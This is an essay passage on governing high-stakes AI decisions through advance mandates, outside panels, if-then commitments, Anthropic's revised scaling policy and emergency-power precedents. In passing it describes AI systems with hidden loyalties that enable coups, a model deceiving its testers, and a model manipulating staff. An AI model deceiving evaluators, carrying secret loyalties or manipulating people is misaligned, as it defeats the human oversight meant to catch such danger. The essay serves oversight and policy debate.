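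*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could make coups easier. Past coups needed the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse or talk. AI that can do their work could remove that protection, especially if it is loyal to one leader. Somebody could also give an AI system a secret loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. Finally, a few people with exclusive access to the most powerful models could use them to plan in private. The paper recommends that developers share more information about what their models can do and how they use them internally, so that nobody can gather this kind of power unnoticed.

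They argue that if the dozen people were planning to take control of a government, a leak would be the best outcome. The leak formula would then measure how well the public was protected, and that protection would weaken as AI replaced staff who might have talked.

A reasonable compromise is for the team to keep its training methods and weights secret from nearly everybody, but not hide what it plans to do with the model. If a plan would work only while no government or court knew about it, that is a strong reason to reject it. An honest team might reply that one leak about a pivotal act could start the race the team hoped to prevent. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell an honest team from a dishonest one.

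Governments face a similar problem with covert operations. In the United States, the president normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary cases can inform only eight congressional leaders. At the illustrative rate, a group of eight has about a 4% chance of leaking a secret within a month. That small risk is worth taking so that somebody outside the executive branch knows about the operation.

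But informing outsiders isn't much use if they can't act on what they learn. In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret programme that monitored Americans' communications without warrants. He wasn't allowed to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it, and kept a sealed copy. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later. If the dozen people confide in only a few outsiders, those outsiders need permission to consult their own expert, and a court or regulator they can go to if they think the team is lying.

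## Settling the procedure before the decision arises

Much of the delay and leakage comes from asking for advice only once the model exists. A year ago, the dozen people had no such model to keep secret, so they could have asked outsiders openly, "If we ever train a model that can do most of our research, on what conditions may it work on its successor?" An answer agreed this way is an advance mandate, a permission or refusal settled before the situation it covers arises.

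Saunders accepts that a team must sometimes keep secrets, but he doesn't think the fear of leaks should be "a trump card applicable in every circumstance". He says a team that refuses to consult should be able to point to a specific threat, based on current intelligence. He also suggests asking outsiders about several hypothetical situations before any of them is possible, which reveals little.

### What a mandate has to contain

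Suppose that last winter the company had agreed these terms with an outside panel of seven:

> Five of the seven panel members must agree before any model may change its successor's training code without a person approving each change. If they have not agreed within 21 days, permission is refused. Any permission covers one model and ends after six months. Within 60 days of each decision, a reviewer chosen by the panel will publish a report on how the company applied these terms.

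The trigger here is a change in what the model is allowed to do, which an outsider can check in the company's software settings. Triggers based on what the model is able to do are harder to observe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, which used a different baseline, produced such a wide range of plausible figures that a company could pass a threshold like this without anyone being able to prove it.

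If a trigger has to depend on a model's ability, it should leave time to prepare. Holden Karnofsky's guide *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) calls this margin a buffer. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the panel needs two months to get ready. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the trigger should be set at about 27 hours, which the best public models have already reached.

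If the panel misses the 21-day limit, the default is refusal, as in American drug approval today. Alternates should be ready to stand in so that members can't block a project by staying away. For switching a model off, the default should be approval, and anyone who sees a danger should be able to act first and explain afterwards.

The panel must already exist when the trigger occurs, and its members must have passed their security checks, which can take months. They should also practise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one, and officials still run exercises that aim for under ten minutes. Regular drills would also keep a rival who heard that the AI panel was meeting from knowing whether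 it had a real decision to make.

Permissions need an expiry date because models and safeguards change. Refusals should stay in force until the panel replaces them, because otherwise the team could wait for them to expire.

The review afterwards can show that the team interpreted the terms too generously, and the panel can then tighten them for the next model. Anthropic's policy includes an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

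### Earlier versions of the idea

AI companies have already tried a weaker form of advance mandate, the if-then commitment. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that even a determined user couldn't get this help and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights.

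People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, because it requires little of them if the model never arrives. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would adopt similar ones.

But the companies chose the triggers themselves, judged whether their models had reached them, and could rewrite the promises. Karnofsky warned at the time that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

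Saunders wants a team that is racing a rival to write down in advance when it would stop, for example if its lead became large enough or the rival became less dangerous. He also wants the team to keep checking that the race is real, so that it doesn't race its "own shadow". He thinks the Manhattan Project might have found out sooner through such checks that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the proposal closest to a full mandate, imagining that the US government has taken over the development of human-level AI and runs it as a single project. Congress would give a board the legal power to stop the work at four checkpoints: before the first stage of training, after it, before internal deployment, and before the model gets any new permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to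 accept it.

Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within the hour, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules should expect to pause. A weakness of the plan is that a board of technical experts would set the acceptable level of risk, which isn't a technical question. A private company could adopt the checkpoints and voting rule now, but it couldn't give its board powers that only Congress can grant.

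### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to doing the latter alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither condition would hold in a close race against a careless competitor.

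Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high.
- The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

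Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then and led the redesign. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If staff had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

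Many readers who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were unconvinced. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. Another wrote that people had relied on it when choosing careers. The main complaint was that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". One commenter pointed out that the people defending the change stood to gain financially from the company's success.

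Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions, that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on a promise. His 2024 guide does discuss an escape clause. But this is a better defense of his own record than of Anthropic's, because Anthropic employees had called the policy binding, and he accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

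Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it had made the promise to itself and could release itself from it. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by 26 May.

Under a real mandate, the panel would have to agree to any change, and a change that loosened the terms would take effect only after, say, six months, so the team couldn't rewrite a rule in the week it applied. *Emergency Unamendability*, a law article, raises the same concern about constitutions. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90%, and the article suggests that an amendment weakening the legal rights of terrorism suspects could well have passed.

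Outsiders should also decide whether a model has reached the trigger, since they lose nothing by finding that it has. Karnofsky concludes instead that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That is sensible for a target such as better computer security, but if nobody can meet the conditions for an irreversible step, the step should wait. The strongest objection to waiting is that a rival may not, and a mandate should cover that case explicitly.

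### Ten days' warning

Suppose a team of a dozen people hears from a source inside a rival company that the rival will give a new model control of its own research in ten days. The source believes the model has been deceiving its testers. One team member proposes using the team's own model to break into the rival's computers and disable them. Nobody outside the team has approved this.

With a standing panel, the next ten days might go as follows.

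| Time | What happens | What could end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The team records its evidence and calls the panel | The team finds that the message is a fake |
| Hour 1 | The panel meets by secure link and forbids any step against the rival for now | The source can't explain how they know |
| Hours 2–12 | Two panel members check the evidence before they hear the team's plan | The date is wrong, or the model is much weaker than the source thought |
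| Hours 12–24 | The panel tells the government, then contacts the rival's directors | The rival explains the evidence or agrees to wait |
| Days 2–4 | Officials consider blocking the deployment, and outside evaluators ask to test the model | The government steps in, or the tests are reassuring |
| Days 5–7 | Someone the panel has chosen argues against the attack, and the panel looks for milder steps | A public warning or a court order is enough |
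| Day 8 | The panel votes on whether to recommend any further action to the government | The panel votes no |
| Days 9–10 | The government decides, and its own officials direct anything it approves | The government refuses |

If the attack would take only a few hours, the team can spend eight days consulting and still be in time. Contacting the rival is the riskiest step, because the rival might deploy early, so the panel could skip it if the government agreed.

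The team is also less likely to be right than it thinks. Its plan makes sense only if the rival will deploy on that date, the model is dangerous, nobody else can stop it, and the attack would work without causing something worse. Suppose the chances of these are 70%, 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 7%, so the attack would be a mistake in about 13 out of 14 such cases.

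People who think humanity's survival is at stake might accept those odds. But the rival could receive an equally alarming message about them and do the same calculation.

The hardest case is when the government refuses and the team is still certain it is right. A mandate shouldn't permit the team to attack anyway, because mistaken teams would use that permission too. Following this rule could be disastrous if the team is right. Whether the team could then be morally justified in breaking it is part of the dispute over pivotal acts.

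### Who may declare an emergency

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) discusses how a state can use exceptional powers without making them permanent. In a crisis, the Roman Senate could ask the two consuls, the republic's chief executives, to appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment couldn't choose himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months and couldn't be reappointed. Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none broke that rule.

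A team that declares an AI emergency should likewise not be the one to use the emergency powers. This is difficult if only its model can do the job. In that case, outside officials should direct the model, and the company should gain nothing from the emergency. For instance, it might have to keep that model out of its own research for a year afterwards. A team that declared an emergency on those terms would be easier to believe.

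Ackerman's proposal makes emergency powers harder to keep as time passes. The government could act alone for one week, or two weeks if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the powers for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the vote. On a panel of seven, these four thresholds would require four, five, five and six votes.

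This would suit a temporary power, such as permission to run an unapproved model while it defends hospitals from a cyberattack. It would not control a single irreversible act, because a later vote could not undo it. For such an act, the panel should need six votes from the start.

Ackerman also considers a suggestion by the legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials in an extreme crisis might openly break the law and ask the public to approve afterwards. He fears that lawlessness, once accepted, would spread. An irreversible act adds another problem, because a public that disapproved could punish the team but couldn't get back what it had lost.

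His design doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. He intended it for terrorist attacks that a state would survive, and he concedes that strict limits are harder to defend when survival is in danger. But he warns that once emergency powers exist, officials will be tempted to use them in lesser crises. President de Gaulle invoked France's emergency powers in 1961 against an attempted military uprising in Algeria and kept them for months after it failed. The exception in an AI mandate should therefore require a specific danger with a date, evidence that someone outside the team has checked, and proof that no slower remedy would arrive in time.

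### Can people consent to something nobody can describe?

The main objection to an advance mandate is that consent has to be informed, and nobody can describe the situation well enough beforehand. Someone who agreed last winter to "AI research under supervision" may have pictured a few programs that people read line by line, and didn't necessarily agree to thousands of agents working overnight. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of yet. After two years of trying, he concluded that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had expected.

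*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines the triggers for a pause that people would have written in 2020, such as AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done these things, or nearly done them.

People may have become used to dangers that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to trust the earlier judgement. Or the first cases of deception may have done less harm than people in 2020 would have predicted, and a rule from that year would have stopped useful work for little benefit. The trigger alone can't show which is true, so it is safer for it to halt the step and summon the panel than to settle the matter permanently.

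The objection is also much stronger against permitting a kind of step than against forbidding it. If a forbidden step turns out to be harmless, the team can describe the real case to the people who forbade it and ask again. But asking again may be too late when a permitted step turns out to be worse than people imagined. A mandate can therefore forbid broadly, but it should permit only what the people who wrote it could describe in some detail.

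Patients can't foresee every illness, so besides leaving written instructions, many name someone they trust to decide for them. Similarly, the public or its representatives could choose the panel and set the highest risk it may accept, and the panel would judge the actual case. The panel would also need the power to declare that the case isn't the one people had agreed to, which would restore the default of refusal.

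Even then, a mandate will work best for decisions that recur, such as the first research use of each new model, because the panel can correct the terms after every round. It will work worst for a pivotal act, which happens once and has no precedent. The dozen people are too late to arrange a mandate for their current model, but training its successor could take three months or more, which is long enough to recruit a panel, clear its members and agree on the terms.
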